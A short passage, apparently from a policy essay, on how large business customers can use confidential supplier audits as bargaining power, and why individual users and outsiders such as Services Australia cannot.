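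A large business could ask to see the audit before it signs a contract, as many already ask software suppliers for confidential security reports. It could use the audit to choose the safer supplier, which would give suppliers a reason to hire auditors that customers trust. Individual users and outsiders such as Services Australia don't have this bargaining power.
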